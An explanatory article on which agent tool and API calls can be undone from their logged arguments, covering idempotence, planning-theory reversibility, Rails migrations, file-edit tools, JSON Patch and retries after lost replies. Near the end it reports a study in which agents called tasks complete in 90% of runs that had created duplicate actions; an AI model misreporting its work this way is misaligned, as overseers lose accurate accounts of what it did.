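# Which API and tool operations can be undone from their arguments alone, and which cannot

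## What an inverse is and when the arguments are enough to find it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model issues a *tool call*, which names an operation (say, `rename_file`) and supplies its *arguments*, the particular values the operation needs (the old name and the new one). The tool, or a server behind it, does the work and sends back a *reply*. The reply may be just a confirmation, or it may contain something new, such as the number of a record the server has just created. A service's application programming interface, or API, is the set of operations it offers to outside programs. Scripts and ordinary applications use the same interfaces, so most of what follows applies to them too.

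A *call log* lists the calls in order, each with its arguments. Whether it holds enough information to undo an agent's mistake varies widely between operations. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, point out that permission to use a tool does not indicate whether a mistake made with it is reversible. Their registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers, and its rules use a call's arguments as well as the tool's name, since the same tool can have a trivial effect with one set of arguments and a permanent effect with another.

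The simplest example is a counter, a service that stores one whole number and lets callers read it, add to it, subtract from it or set it. If the log shows `add 5`, anyone can undo it with `subtract 5` without knowing what the number was. But `set to 5` can't be undone from the log entry alone, because the entry would be the same whether the counter was previously at 3, 40,000 or 5.

### Inverses, compensations and the boundary of the state

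An *inverse* of a call is a later call, or a sequence of calls, that returns the state exactly to what it was before. *State* here means everything within a declared boundary that the call could change and that an undo ought to restore. The boundary has to be declared because almost nothing has an inverse without one. If the counter also stores the time of its last change, for example, `subtract 5` restores the number but leaves a new time. The IETF's *HTTP Semantics*, the internet standard for requests between web clients and servers, similarly classifies read-only requests as safe even though most servers add a line to a log file after every response.

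When the earlier state can't be restored exactly, a later action may still make amends for the effect. This is called a *compensation*, and a correction sent after a mistaken email is an example. Whether an action is an inverse or a compensation depends on what the state includes. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a shopping agent that moves between a few states, such as "in cart", "not shipped" and "shipped". Every action has a cost of 1 except returning an item, which has a cost of 10. Taking an item out of the cart therefore costs 1. Getting from "shipped" back to "in cart" takes a return, a new search and a new add, for a total of 12, and because the item may become unavailable before the last step, the worst-case cost has no upper limit. Under the paper's definitions this route still counts as a reversal, because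 the state records only how far the purchase has got, not the cost. If the state also included the buyer's bank balance, a return that carries a fee would be a compensation.

### Where the information can lie

Undoing a call requires knowing which call reverses it and what values to pass. Those values can come from four places, or they may not be available at all.

| Where the information lies | On the counter | How to undo it |
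|---|---|---|
| In the arguments | `add 5` | `subtract 5` |
| In the reply | `set to 5`, on a service whose reply reports the number it replaced | `set to` the number in the reply |
| In a prior value that the caller read before the call | The caller reads 3, writes it down, then sends `set to 5` | `set to 3` |
| In history kept by the server | `set to 5`, on a service that stores every past number | Ask the service to restore the earlier number |
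| Nowhere | `set to 5`, with no copy anywhere | No inverse |

Four of the five rows show the same command. Which row applies depends on how the service implements `set` and on what the caller did beforehand.

The caller most needs the reply for an undo when an operation creates something, because the server often chooses the new object's name or number. This *server-assigned identifier* first appears in the reply, and without it the caller does not know what to delete. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command shell driven by a language model, proposes that future APIs include an "undo context" in every reply, with the information needed to start an undo and any limits on it, such as a deadline. A service that called other services would combine their contexts with its own, for instance by passing on the earliest deadline. *NaSh* acknowledges that some calls would still not support undo.

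The *prior value* is the content that a call replaced or removed, and databases call a saved copy of it a *before-image*. The caller has to save this copy before the call runs. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes how the coding agent OpenDev does this. Each entry in its operation log holds the type of operation, the file path, a timestamp, an identifier and the file's content before the operation. To undo the latest entry, the system deletes a file that the agent created, or uses the saved content to restore a file that the agent modified or deleted. The log holds much more information than a list of commands, and it covers only the changes that the agent makes through its own file tools.

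*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same discipline to several agents that share one live system, requiring every write to register an inverse before it executes. In Kubernetes, software that manages applications across a cluster of machines, an agent changes the cluster by applying a manifest, a file that describes the desired configuration. The inverse is to apply the previous manifest, which the new command does not contain, so it has to be fetched first. Undoing a deletion of structured data also requires information from the earlier state. In *Baseline* (2025), a system that versions data by recording the operations on it, the inverse of a delete is a sequence of operations that re-inserts the element at the location it had in the earlier state and then rebuilds the value it had there.

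Server history includes old versions and soft-deleted objects. A *soft delete* hides an object but keeps it restorable, usually for a fixed period, and a *purge* then removes it permanently. After a *hard delete*, the service offers no way to recover the content, so it is lost unless someone saved a copy. All five rows of the table also assume no *later write*, which is a change that anyone makes between the original call and the attempt to undo it.

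### The test for an argument-only inverse

The first row of the table is the one that a plain call log can serve, and it has an exact test. Take an operation with arguments x. Let D be the set of starting states in which that call can run, and write f(s) for the state that the call leaves when it starts from s. The operation has an *argument-only inverse* if there is a rule g that turns the arguments x into a call, or a sequence of calls, g(x), such that

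for every s in D, running g(x) from f(s) ends in s.

The rule must determine g(x) from the arguments alone, and the same g(x) must work for every starting state. Requiring only that each starting state can be restored by some operation would be a much weaker condition. For `add 5`, f(s) = s + 5 and g gives `subtract 5`, which works because (s + 5) − 5 = s for every s. For `set to 5`, f(s) = 5 for every s. Undoing it takes `set to 3` if the counter began at 3 and `set to 8` if it began at 8, but the arguments are identical in both cases, so no single g(x) works for both.

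An operation is *one-to-one*, or injective, if it never turns two different starting states into the same final state. An operation that is not one-to-one has no argument-only inverse. Suppose that, with the same arguments x, it turns both s₁ and s₂ into t. Then g(x) is the same call in both cases and starts from the same state t, so it produces a single result, which cannot be both s₁ and s₂.

Inspecting the system afterwards does not help either if two starting states can lead to the same later state. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem even for undo procedures that may inspect the current state before choosing each step. From the shared state, the procedure cannot determine which starting state to return to, so no single procedure is guaranteed to work for both. The missing information has to come from outside the current state,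 in practice from a reply, a saved copy or a history.

Being one-to-one is necessary but not enough, because the API must also offer calls that restore the earlier state. Suppose a counter's API accepts only positive additions and has no `subtract` or `set`. `add 5` is still one-to-one, and anyone can work out the previous number, but no available call can lower the counter. *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) gives an example with trucks on one-way roads. Driving from A to B changes only the truck's location and is possible only if the truck is at A, so its starting state is always known. If there are roads from B to C and from C to A, those two drives undo the first one. If no route leads from B back to A, the drive is irreversible even though the truck's earlier location is known.

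An operation can also be one-to-one and still not be undoable from its arguments alone. Suppose the original counter had a `double` call. No two numbers have the same double, so the new value determines the old one. But getting from 14 back to 7 takes `subtract 7`, getting from 20 back to 10 takes `subtract 10`, and no fixed sequence of adding, subtracting, setting and doubling does both. A caller can still undo the call by reading the 14, halving it and setting the counter to the result, as long as nobody has changed the counter in the meantime. This undo works, but it depends on the counter's current value. If the API offered a `halve` call, the caller could undo `double` without reading the counter.

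### Uniform reversibility in the planning literature

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal, have studied the same question because an irreversible action can make the goal unreachable. Much of this work uses STRIPS, a formalism from 1971 in which a state is the set of facts that are true. An action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it can run), facts it adds and facts it deletes.

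In *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020) proposed *uniform reversibility*, which means that one fixed sequence of actions, the reverse plan, undoes an action regardless of the state in which it ran. A companion workshop paper, *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set Programming*, defines it compactly. For a set of states S, an action a is uniformly S-reversible if there is a sequence of actions π such that, for each state s in S where a can run, π can run in the resulting state and restores s. This is the test above, with the call as a and g(x) as π.

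The paper illustrates this with a world that contains a single fact, f, and two actions. The action del-f requires f to be true and makes it false. The action add-f requires nothing and makes f true. If del-f has run, f must have been true beforehand, so add-f always reverses it. How to reverse add-f depends on the starting state. If f was false, del-f reverses it. If f was already true, add-f changed nothing, and the right reversal is to do nothing. Both cases end in the same state, so no single sequence of actions works for both. Each starting state still has its own reverse plan, so Canonaco and colleagues treat universality (every starting state has a reverse plan) and uniformity (the same plan works for all of them) as independent requirements.

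Both actions affect the same fact, but only del-f checks it first. Del-f runs only if f is true, so if it succeeds, f must have been true before. Add-f can run from any starting state, so its success doesn't show whether f was already true.

Unlike these small actions, API operations take arguments. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, covers action templates with parameters, such as "load package p onto truck t at location l". A reversal here is one fixed sequence of templates, with a fixed rule for filling in their parameters, that undoes the original action. It can depend on the objects that the action named, but not on the rest of the state. For loading, the reversal is "unload p from t at l", with the same three objects, whatever the package, truck and location. A developer can therefore determine whether an operation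 is reversible in this way once per operation instead of once per call.

#### Only what the precondition mentions

Chrpa and colleagues proved a theorem that considerably narrows the search for reverse plans. They describe a state by variables that each have one value at a time. They assume that every variable has at least two possible values and that the action changes only variables mentioned in its precondition. Under these assumptions, one reverse plan works for every state in which the action can run if and only if there is a reverse plan whose actions involve only variables in that precondition.

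Morak and colleagues prove their 2026 version with the same merging argument. Suppose a step in the original action or the reverse plan sets a fact p that the original precondition does not mention. The action can then run from two starting states that differ only in p. Once the step has set p, both runs are in the same state, so the remaining steps cannot return each run to its own starting state. A step that only requires p also breaks the plan, because it cannot run if p was false at the start.

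For API calls, the theorem rules out a state-independent reverse for any *blind overwrite*, a write that replaces content without stating or checking what was there. It does not rule out a reverse for `add 5`, even though that call doesn't check the counter either. STRIPS has only absolute effects, which make a fact true or false whatever it was before, while an increment is relative. Putting the counter into STRIPS would therefore take separate actions for "go from 3 to 8", "go from 4 to 9" and so on, each with the old value in its precondition. So an operation can pass the test either by shifting the state by an amount that the arguments give or by stating the value it replaces. For example, a call `change 3 to 5` that fails unless the counter is at 3 states the old value, and its inverse is `change 5 to 3`.

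#### Which starting states count

Whether an operation has an inverse can depend on the set of states S. Suppose the counter has a ceiling of 100 and `add 5` silently stops there. Then 97 and 98 both become 100, and `subtract 5` gives 95 each time. The operation therefore has no inverse over all starting values, though it still has one over starting values up to 95. If the service instead rejects an addition that would pass the ceiling, starting values above 95 are no longer in D, because the call cannot run from them, and `subtract 5` undoes every call that succeeds.

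Chrpa and colleagues vary their truck example in a similar way, allowing a truck to enter a location only if the location is free. The detour from B through C to A then requires C to be free. The original drive from A to B does not require this, so the detour no longer undoes the drive in every state. It still does in states where C is free.

Even the loading example needs a restriction of this kind if plain STRIPS is taken literally. "The package is at the depot" and "the package is in the truck" are separate facts there, so the set of all possible states includes an absurd one in which both hold. Loading and then unloading from that state leaves the package only at the depot, which doesn't restore the original state. With a single variable for the package's position, as in the 2021 paper, the absurd state cannot arise and unloading always reverses loading. API designers face the same choice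 when they decide which combinations of values a service will accept, because an undo doesn't have to handle the states they exclude.

#### How hard it is to find a reverse plan

Checking a candidate reverse plan is quick. By the theorem, only facts in the precondition matter, so it is enough to start from a state containing just those facts, run the action and then the plan, and check that the starting state is restored. The workshop paper implements this as a small program that picks an action, guesses a plan of a given length, and keeps the plan if every step can run and the last one ends in the state where the action began.

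Deciding whether an action has a uniform reverse plan for all states, with a length that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, is NP-complete. A proposed plan is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. If the plan has to work only for states that satisfy a given condition, the problem is harder under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, because checking one representative state is no longer enough. With no limit on length, the version for all states is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself. Morak and colleagues showed in 2026 that this version is no harder for action templates with parameters, though the question becomes undecidable with arbitrary logical conditions on the states.

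These results probably matter less for everyday tool calls than they may seem to, because when an API offers a direct opposite for an operation, a developer can write the pair down in a minute. The search takes a lot of computation when undoing an operation requires several others, as it did for the truck.

### Why idempotent operations fail the test

An operation is *idempotent* if it leaves the same state whether it runs once or several times. Sending `set to 5` twice has the same effect as sending it once, while sending `add 5` twice adds 10. API designers value idempotence highly, but it conflicts with having an inverse that can be computed from the arguments alone. The three-line proof holds the arguments fixed and assumes that the call can run in any state.

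1. Idempotence means that f(f(s)) = f(s) for every s.
2. So f takes the state f(s) and the state s to the same result.
3. If f is one-to-one, two states with the same result are the same state, and therefore f(s) = s.

Since s was arbitrary, an operation that is both idempotent and one-to-one changes nothing. Any idempotent operation that does change something must therefore map at least two states to the same state, and by the earlier argument it has no argument-only inverse that works on all of them. The proof does not cover del-f because it assumes that the call can run in any state. After one del-f, f is false and a second call cannot run, so the first line of the proof does not apply.

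The converse fails. A call that halves the counter and rounds down is not idempotent, and it still merges 6 and 7 into 3.

Lyu and colleagues use idempotence to sort the writes that agents make. A *blind write* sets the state to a value that doesn't depend on the earlier state, as when an agent overwrites a configuration key or deletes an entry, and repeating it is harmless. A *read-modify-write* builds on the earlier state, as when an agent appends to a list, and repeating it is not harmless. Some partial updates build on the earlier state but can still run twice without further effect, and Lyu and colleagues class these with the read-modify-writes to be cautious. For undoing operations from a log, however, the proof groups them with the blind writes.

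#### PUT and DELETE

In HTTP, a PUT request stores the content it carries at a web address, replacing anything already there, and a DELETE request removes what is there. The IETF standard classifies both as idempotent, so neither can be undone from its arguments alone in every state. The log of a PUT contains the address and the new content, while the log of a DELETE contains little more than the address.

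*DELETE*, a section of the HTTP standard (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), compares the method to the Unix command `rm`. The method removes the link between the address and the content, but the server may or may not destroy the content and reclaim the storage. A caller therefore cannot tell from the method alone whether the server still has the content.

HTTP also lets a client attach conditions to a request, which serve the same purpose as the precondition in del-f. With the header `If-None-Match: *`, a PUT runs only if nothing exists at the address. The address is therefore always empty before the PUT runs, and a DELETE of the same address restores that state.

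The `If-Match` header carries an entity tag, a short label that the server assigns to a particular version of the content, and the request goes ahead only if the current version has that tag. Only one starting content is therefore possible, so the operation is trivially one-to-one. But the tag may be a revision number or a hash, and nobody can rebuild a document from either. A PUT of the old document would undo the operation, but the arguments do not contain enough to write out that PUT, and the test requires a rule g that somebody could actually compute. The tag is still useful if the client has saved a copy. If a client fetches a document with its tag, and then sends a PUT on condition that the tag still matches, the saved document is the one that the PUT replaced.

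For conditional requests, the log must also record whether the call succeeded. A PUT that fails its condition changes nothing, so "undoing" it with a DELETE would remove a document that someone else put there. Even a success code doesn't guarantee that the call made the change, because the IETF standard lets a server report success when an `If-Match` condition fails but the change appears to be in place already. Another client may have made it.

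#### Why designers want idempotence anyway

A connection sometimes fails after the server has carried out a request but before its reply arrives. A client that sent a PUT and got no reply can send it again, because if the first request got through, the second has no further intended effect. Under the HTTP standard, clients should not automatically retry a request whose method is not idempotent unless they can tell that a repeat is safe or that the first request never took effect.

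Suppose a client sends `add 5` to the counter and the connection drops before the reply arrives. If the client retries, the counter may go up by 10. If it tries to undo the call, it may subtract 5 from a number that never went up. The argument-only inverse is correct only if the call ran, and without the reply the client can't tell whether it did. A client that sent `set to 5` can retry safely, but it can undo the call only if somebody kept the old number. For a service that receives many requests over an unreliable network, lost replies are routine and undo requests are presumably rare, which would explain why designers tend to prefer operations that are safe to retry over ones that can be undone from their arguments.

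A server can make an idempotent request reversible by keeping a revision history. The IETF standard applies idempotence only to the effect that the client requested, so a server may keep a separate history entry for each repeated request. Two identical PUTs leave the page in the same state as one, but they add two entries to the history. The first entry can hold the content that the first PUT replaced, and a client with access to the history can then restore the page without having saved anything itself.

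## Operations whose arguments contain their own inverse

Four kinds of call can be undone from their arguments alone: relative changes such as `add 5`, renames and moves, creations under a name the caller chose, and changes that state both the old and new values. Each kind can be undone this way only if a certain condition held, and the log entry often looks the same whether or not it did.

A relative change can be undone from its arguments only if the arithmetic neither stops at a limit nor rounds. Many programs store numbers in 64-bit floating point, which can't represent every whole number above 2⁵³. In that format, adding 1 to 9,007,199,254,740,992 leaves the number unchanged. Subtracting 1 to undo the addition then gives 9,007,199,254,740,991, which is one less than the original number.

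Reversing a rename or move restores the original state only if the call replaced nothing at the target. If it did replace something, the reverse call returns the moved item but does not bring back the item it replaced. *JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Patch* (Bryan and Nottingham, 2013) defines a standard format for edits to JSON documents, which hold data as named members and ordered arrays. Its `move` operation replaces any member that already exists at the target. Moving `/a` to `/b` therefore turns both `{"a": 1}` and `{"a": 1, "b": 2}` into `{"b": 1}`, and moving `/b` back to `/a` restores only the first. Within an array, `move` inserts the value and shifts its neighbors instead of replacing one, so moving it back always restores the original order.

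A call that creates something under a chosen name can be undone from its arguments only if the service rejects names already in use. If an add-if-absent call succeeds whether or not the name exists, only the reply could show whether it created anything. JSON Patch's `add` operation lacks this safeguard because it overwrites an existing member. It can also append a value to the end of an array. Appending loses no data, but removing the new element requires its index, which the arguments don't contain.

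When a call's arguments include both the old and new values, the caller can undo the change by repeating the call with the two swapped, provided the stated old value was correct. Some services check the old value before making the change, and others accept whatever the caller wrote.

### Ruby on Rails' CommandRecorder

The web framework Ruby on Rails computes inverses from recorded commands. Developers change the structure of a Rails database through migrations, short scripts of commands such as `add_column` and `rename_table`. The class that reverses these commands, documented in Ruby on Rails' *ActiveRecord::Migration::CommandRecorder*, looks up an inversion rule for each command and passes it the command's arguments. The rule computes the inverse without reading the database, so a log of the commands would be enough to compute it. If there is no rule, or if the arguments lack something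 the rule needs, Rails raises an `IrreversibleMigration` exception.

| Recorded command | Computed inverse |
|---|---|
| `rename_table :old, :new` | `rename_table :new, :old` |
| `remove_column :users, :eye_colour, :string` | `add_column :users, :eye_colour, :string` |
| `remove_column :users, :eye_colour` | Exception: no type |
| `drop_table :users`, with a block that lists the columns | `create_table :users`, with the same block |
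| `drop_table :users` | Exception: no block |
| `change_column_default :posts, :state, from: nil, to: "draft"` | `change_column_default :posts, :state, from: "draft", to: nil` |
| `change_column_default :posts, :state, "draft"` | Exception: no `:from` and `:to` |
| `change_column :products, :price, :string` | Exception: no rule |

The second and third rows delete the same column, and the developer supplies the type only so that Rails can recreate the column later. The same goes for the block after `drop_table`, which is attached Ruby code that describes the table's columns. Until 2015, `change_column_default` took only the new default, so Rails couldn't reverse it. Rails then added the form with `:from` and `:to`, which made the command reversible without changing what it does to the database.

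Rails cannot reverse `change_column` automatically because its arguments give only the column's new type. Ruby on Rails' *Active Record Migrations* works around this with a `reversible` block, in which the developer writes out both directions. In its example, the migration changes the price column to a string, and the rollback changes it back to an integer. The developer must already know that the column was an integer.

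One command may need several to undo it. If `remove_columns` removes two string columns, the inverse is two `add_column` commands. When a migration contains several commands, the recorder also reverses their order. Suppose a migration renames `users` to `members` and then adds a column to `members`. The rollback has to remove the column first, because once the table is named `users` again, there is no `members` table to remove it from.

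Because the arguments determine whether an operation can be undone, software can check this before the operation runs. RuboCop, a Ruby code checker, has a rule (reproduced on gem.sh) that flags a reversible-style migration if it calls `remove_columns` without a type. A similar check could run on an agent's tool call before the agent sends it.

#### What the recorder does not check

The recorder checks that the required arguments are present but cannot check that they are correct. If a developer writes `from: nil` for a column whose default was "archived", the rollback sets the default to nil. The source code in gem.sh's *ActiveRecord::Migration::CommandRecorder* also accepts an empty block after `drop_table`, and the rollback then creates a table without the columns the block should have listed. To restore a removed column, the recorder requires only the column's type, so if the column also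 had a default value and the developer left it out, the restored column has no default.

`change_column_null` sets whether a column may be empty. In an older version of the code on gem.sh, its inverse flips that true-or-false value, which is correct only if the command changed the setting. If the column already had the requested setting, the command did nothing and the rollback changes the setting to its opposite. This is the same as the `add-f` problem from the planning literature.

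These inverses also restore only the structure of the database. `rename_table` doesn't change the rows, so its inverse is exact for them too. But after `remove_column` and its inverse, the `users` table has an `eye_colour` column of the right type with none of the users' eye colors in it. `add_column` is therefore an inverse of `remove_column` only if the declared state excludes the rows, and no argument that Rails requires would change that.

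The tutorial *Irreversible Rails Migrations* uses this same column as its example. Rails could reverse the command automatically, but the tutorial's migration explicitly raises the exception on rollback because the deletion destroyed data. The Ruby on Rails documentation also says that migrations that irrecoverably destroy something should raise this exception. The developer has to decide when to do so, since the recorder would accept the command.

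### Replacing text in a file

Coding agents often edit a file by replacing one passage with another. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a call to the Edit tool gives the text to find, `old_string`, and its replacement, `new_string`. The old string must match the file exactly, and it must appear only once unless the call sets `replace_all`, which replaces every occurrence. Because the logged call contains both versions of the passage, the natural way to undo the edit is to send the same call with the strings swapped.

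Swapping the old and new strings undoes a typical edit. Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, the documentation for a similar tool that developers can add to their own applications, shows a model adding a missing colon to the end of a line of Python. Both strings contain the whole statement, so swapping them removes the colon. The edit is not idempotent, though. The new string still contains the old one, so an accidental repeat would add a second colon.

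The swap needs the new string to appear exactly once after the edit. Some very short files show what happens otherwise.

| File before | Replacement | File after | Result of the swapped call |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a c` | `a` with `b` | `b c` | `a c`, the original |
| `a b` | `a` with `b` | `b b` | Error: two matches |
| `a b` | `a` with `b`, replace all | `b b` | `a a`, which is wrong |
| `do not run` | `not ` with nothing | `do run` | Depends on the tool |

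In the second row, a file that began as `b a` would also have become `b b`, so you can't tell from the log which `b` is new. The uniqueness check at least turns this into an error and leaves the file unchanged.

With `replace_all` there is no such check, so the swapped call can succeed and produce a file that never existed. For example, if an agent renames the variable `count` to `total` throughout a file that already has another variable called `total`, the swap renames both to `count`. Roo Code, another coding agent, has a similar tool, `edit_file`, that lets the caller state how many replacements to expect and fails if the number is different. That prevents some mistakes, but a count does not record the positions of the replacements. Replacing `a` with `b` turns both `a b` and `b a` into `b b` with one replacement each, so the count cannot identify which text to restore.

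Even with a uniqueness check, the swapped call can fail to restore the file. The sample code in Anthropic's documentation counts matches with Python's `count`, which skips overlapping ones. Replacing `x` with `aa` in the file `ax` gives `aaa`. `count` returns 1 for `aa` in `aaa`, so the swapped call goes ahead and produces `xa` instead of `ax`. Letters rarely overlap this way, but spaces in indentation might.

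#### Deleting a passage

When the new string is empty, the arguments contain the deleted text but not its position. For example, `do not run` and `not do run` both become `do run` after the agent deletes `not `. Swapping the two strings to undo the deletion produces a call with an empty old string, which tools handle differently. In Roo Code's tool, an empty old string on an existing file means "append", so the swap would put `not ` at the end of the file. In CommonsWare's documentation for another editing tool, it means "overwrite the whole file", so the swap would replace the file's entire contents with `not `.

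The agent can avoid the problem by including some of the surrounding text. Replacing `do not run` with `do run` produces the same file, but the arguments now show where `not` belongs, and swapping the old and new strings undoes the edit as long as `do run` appears nowhere else. The instructions for the coding agent Crush, on git.secluded.site, already ask for three to five lines of context on each side of a change so that the old string identifies a single place. Those lines will usually also make the new string unique, so the edit can be undone.

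Anthropic's text editor tool also has an `insert` command, whose arguments give a line number and the full text to insert. The tool has no command that deletes by line number, so undoing an insertion means replacing the inserted text with nothing, which again requires that text to be unique. The October 2024 version of the tool included an `undo_edit` command, but Anthropic removed it in April 2025. The documentation recommends that applications back up files before letting the model edit them. A backup also makes it possible to undo `create`, which writes a whole file and whose arguments don't include the contents of any earlier one.

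Claude Code has a separate tool for editing notebooks, which are documents that mix text with cells of runnable code. Its "replace" mode takes a cell's ID and overwrites the cell's source. The call doesn't have to include the old source, so a log of the call isn't enough to restore the cell. An ordinary Edit call that made the same change would include the text it replaced.

### Diffs and JSON Patch

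A *diff* lists the changes that turn one version of a file into another, and the program `patch` applies them. In the unified format, a minus sign marks each line to remove and a plus sign each line to add, usually with a few unchanged lines around them. The option `-R` undoes the changes by swapping the two sides of each block before applying it, according to GNU's manual. This works for deletions too, because the diff contains the deleted lines and their position.

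An older format, the ed script, consists of commands for the text editor `ed`, such as "delete line 3" or "replace line 3 with this text". It produces the same new file but does not contain the lines it removes. GNU's *ed Scripts* notes that the format therefore lacks the information needed to recover the old file from the new one. DragonFly BSD's *patch.1*, a manual page for another version of `patch`, gives this as the reason `-R` does not work on ed scripts.

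Because a diff includes the old lines, `patch` can often detect that someone is applying it for the second time. The first block no longer fits but its reverse does, and GNU `patch` then offers to undo the patch. Detection fails for some diffs that begin by inserting lines with no surrounding context, because such an insertion fits anywhere, much like an empty old string.

Like an ed script, a JSON Patch does not record old values by default. Its `remove` operation contains only a location, and `replace` contains a location and the new value. But the standard also has a `test` operation, which compares the value at a location with one in the arguments. If the two differ, the patch fails, and if it was sent in an HTTP PATCH request, the whole document stays unchanged. Placing a `test` before each `remove` or `replace` therefore records the old value in the log, and if the patch succeeds, that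 value was correct.

For the document `{"status": "draft", "owner": "Ana"}`, a reversible patch could test that the status is "draft", replace it with "final", test that the owner is "Ana" and remove the owner. The inverse undoes these changes in reverse order, adding the owner "Ana", then testing that the status is "final" and replacing it with "draft".

cujojs' *JSON Diff and Patch*, a JavaScript library, writes these tests by default and requires them for computing an inverse. A developer can turn them off to get smaller patches that are no longer invertible. The Go library in pkg.go.dev's *jsondiff* (2025) makes the tests optional, and its documentation defines an error for an operation that lacks one.

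Both libraries also exclude `copy`, because inverting it twice is ambiguous. Copying a value to an unused name can be undone by removing the copy, but someone who later wanted to invert that removal could not tell whether to use `copy` or `add`. An agent that only needs to undo its own mistake can ignore this ambiguity.

According to the documentation on pkg.go.dev, an `add` needs no test because a `remove` reverses it. That is safe for the patches the library generates for new members, because it has compared the two complete documents and found the member missing from the original. An agent that writes its own `add` may overwrite an existing value. JSON Patch has no direct test for absence, so the agent would have to test the whole object that will contain the new member.

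Another library, npm's *json-patch-extended*, stores the old value as an extra property of the `remove` or `replace` operation. This is more compact than a separate test, and it is enough for an undo if the stored value is right. However, Bryan and Nottingham require software to ignore properties that the standard doesn't define for an operation, so a server that follows the standard will apply the patch without checking the old value. As with `:from` in a Rails migration, the value's accuracy depends on the program that wrote it.

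All these formats require the old value to be read before the call. A diff program reads both versions of the file, and a JSON library reads both documents. A caller that saves the old value privately can also undo the call, but if the value is in the arguments, anyone with the log can undo it.

### Deletes that state what they delete

Route 53 is Amazon's service for managing DNS records, which connect domain names to server addresses. AWS's *ChangeResourceRecordSets* requires a DELETE request to repeat all the values used to create the record. To delete the record that points `test.example.com` to 192.0.2.44, a caller must send the name, the record type, the address and the length of time other servers may keep a copy. If the values differ from the current ones, the request fails with an error, according to AWS's *How do I troubleshoot errors that I receive*.

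The log of a successful DELETE therefore contains the complete record, and a CREATE with the same values restores it. Likewise, a DELETE with the same values undoes a successful CREATE. CREATE fails if the record already exists, so its success means that no record of that name and type existed before.

Route 53's third action, UPSERT, creates the record if it is missing and updates it if it exists. The request contains only the new values, so its log can't show whether a record already existed or what the old address was. It's therefore unclear whether the undo should delete the record or change it back.

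A caller can make the same update reversible by putting a DELETE of the old record and a CREATE of the new one in a single request. AWS applies either all the changes in a request or none of them, so a failed CREATE can't leave the domain without its record. To undo the update, the caller deletes the new values and creates the old ones, again in a single request.

Anyone can reverse a Route 53 delete from the log, because the caller has to include the contents of the deleted record in the arguments. This makes the delete safer than the update, despite its name. HTTP's DELETE takes only a URL, so its arguments don't show what was deleted. A rule that sorted an agent's calls by verb would therefore misclassify one of the two deletes.

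## Operations whose inverse depends on the reply

Suppose an agent calls `create_issue` in a team's issue tracker with the title "Login fails", and the tracker stores the new issue as number 4127. The inverse is `delete_issue 4127`, but the tracker assigns that number, and the agent first sees it in the reply. Creating the issue destroyed nothing, so a log of both arguments and replies contains everything needed to undo the call.

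Some systems report a new identifier only if the caller asks for it. In PostgreSQL, a `serial` column numbers new rows automatically, but a plain `INSERT` doesn't return the number. The caller can get it by ending the command with `RETURNING id`, as PostgreSQL's *Returning Data from Modified Rows* explains. Otherwise, the caller has to search for the row by its contents, and several rows may match.

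### When the reply is lost

A dropped connection can leave the agent without the number even though the call worked:

1. The agent sends `create_issue` with the title "Login fails".
2. The tracker creates issue 4127 and sends its reply.
3. The connection drops before the reply arrives, and the agent's call times out. The log now holds the title and a timeout, but no number.
4. The agent tries again. The tracker creates issue 4128, and this time the reply arrives.

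Undoing the logged calls deletes issue 4128 and leaves 4127 in place. If the agent had not retried, nobody could tell from the log whether there was anything to delete.

The agent could search for the issue before retrying. But an empty search result could mean that the first request failed for good, is still running, or finished but doesn't show up in the search yet. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) uses these three possibilities to score agents' decisions after a timeout. The table shows how many issues exist in the end. An *idempotency key* is a value that the caller attaches to a request so that the server can recognize a repeat.

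| What the agent does after the empty search | First request failed | First request still running | First request finished, search out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retries with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Does not retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Retrying without a key gives the same results as retrying with a different key. Adding a key only on the retry doesn't help either, because the first request didn't include it.

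Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine language models on six simulated services, including a ticket system, a mail service and a billing service, while the test software injected faults. The models had instructions to perform every action exactly once. When the request had finished and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models created a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked before retrying. When the request was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds after it was sent, the same models created a duplicate in 56% of runs.

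Agents that waited before retrying did no better. All 123 that waited at least a minute created a duplicate. Most used a search with a documented delay and counted that delay from the error. With a 120-second delay, for example, an issue created 90 seconds after the error doesn't appear in the search until 210 seconds after it, so an agent that searches at 120 seconds still finds nothing.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem if a request can be delayed for an unlimited time. An agent that always completes the task must retry at some point if the first request has failed for good. If the request is merely slow and takes effect after that point, the agent has observed the same things by then, so it still retries and the task is done twice.

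If the delay has a known limit, the agent can wait that long before checking. In the 90-second case, software that waited two minutes (plus any search delay) before checking got 99% of runs right. But when delays ranged up to two hours, waiting an hour got only 84% right and took about 50 minutes per run on average. Mansoor and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, also check before retrying when a service doesn't accept keys, and describe the remaining window for duplicates as small. That is probably fair for a service that finishes its work quickly, but the size of the window depends on how late a request can take effect.

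The network may deliver a request twice, so the server carries it out twice while the agent sees one ordinary success. This produced duplicates in 74% of the strongest models' runs. An undo based on the log would delete one object and miss the other. The agents' reports would seldom help find the missed object, since the agents reported the task as completed in 90% of all runs with a duplicate.

### Identifiers chosen by the caller

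If the caller chooses the identifier, the log contains it before the caller sends the request. According to AWS's *put_item*, every request to store an item in DynamoDB, Amazon's key-value database, must include the item's primary key, which identifies it in the table. An agent can generate a long random key, store the item under it, and later use the same key to delete the item, even if the reply never arrived.

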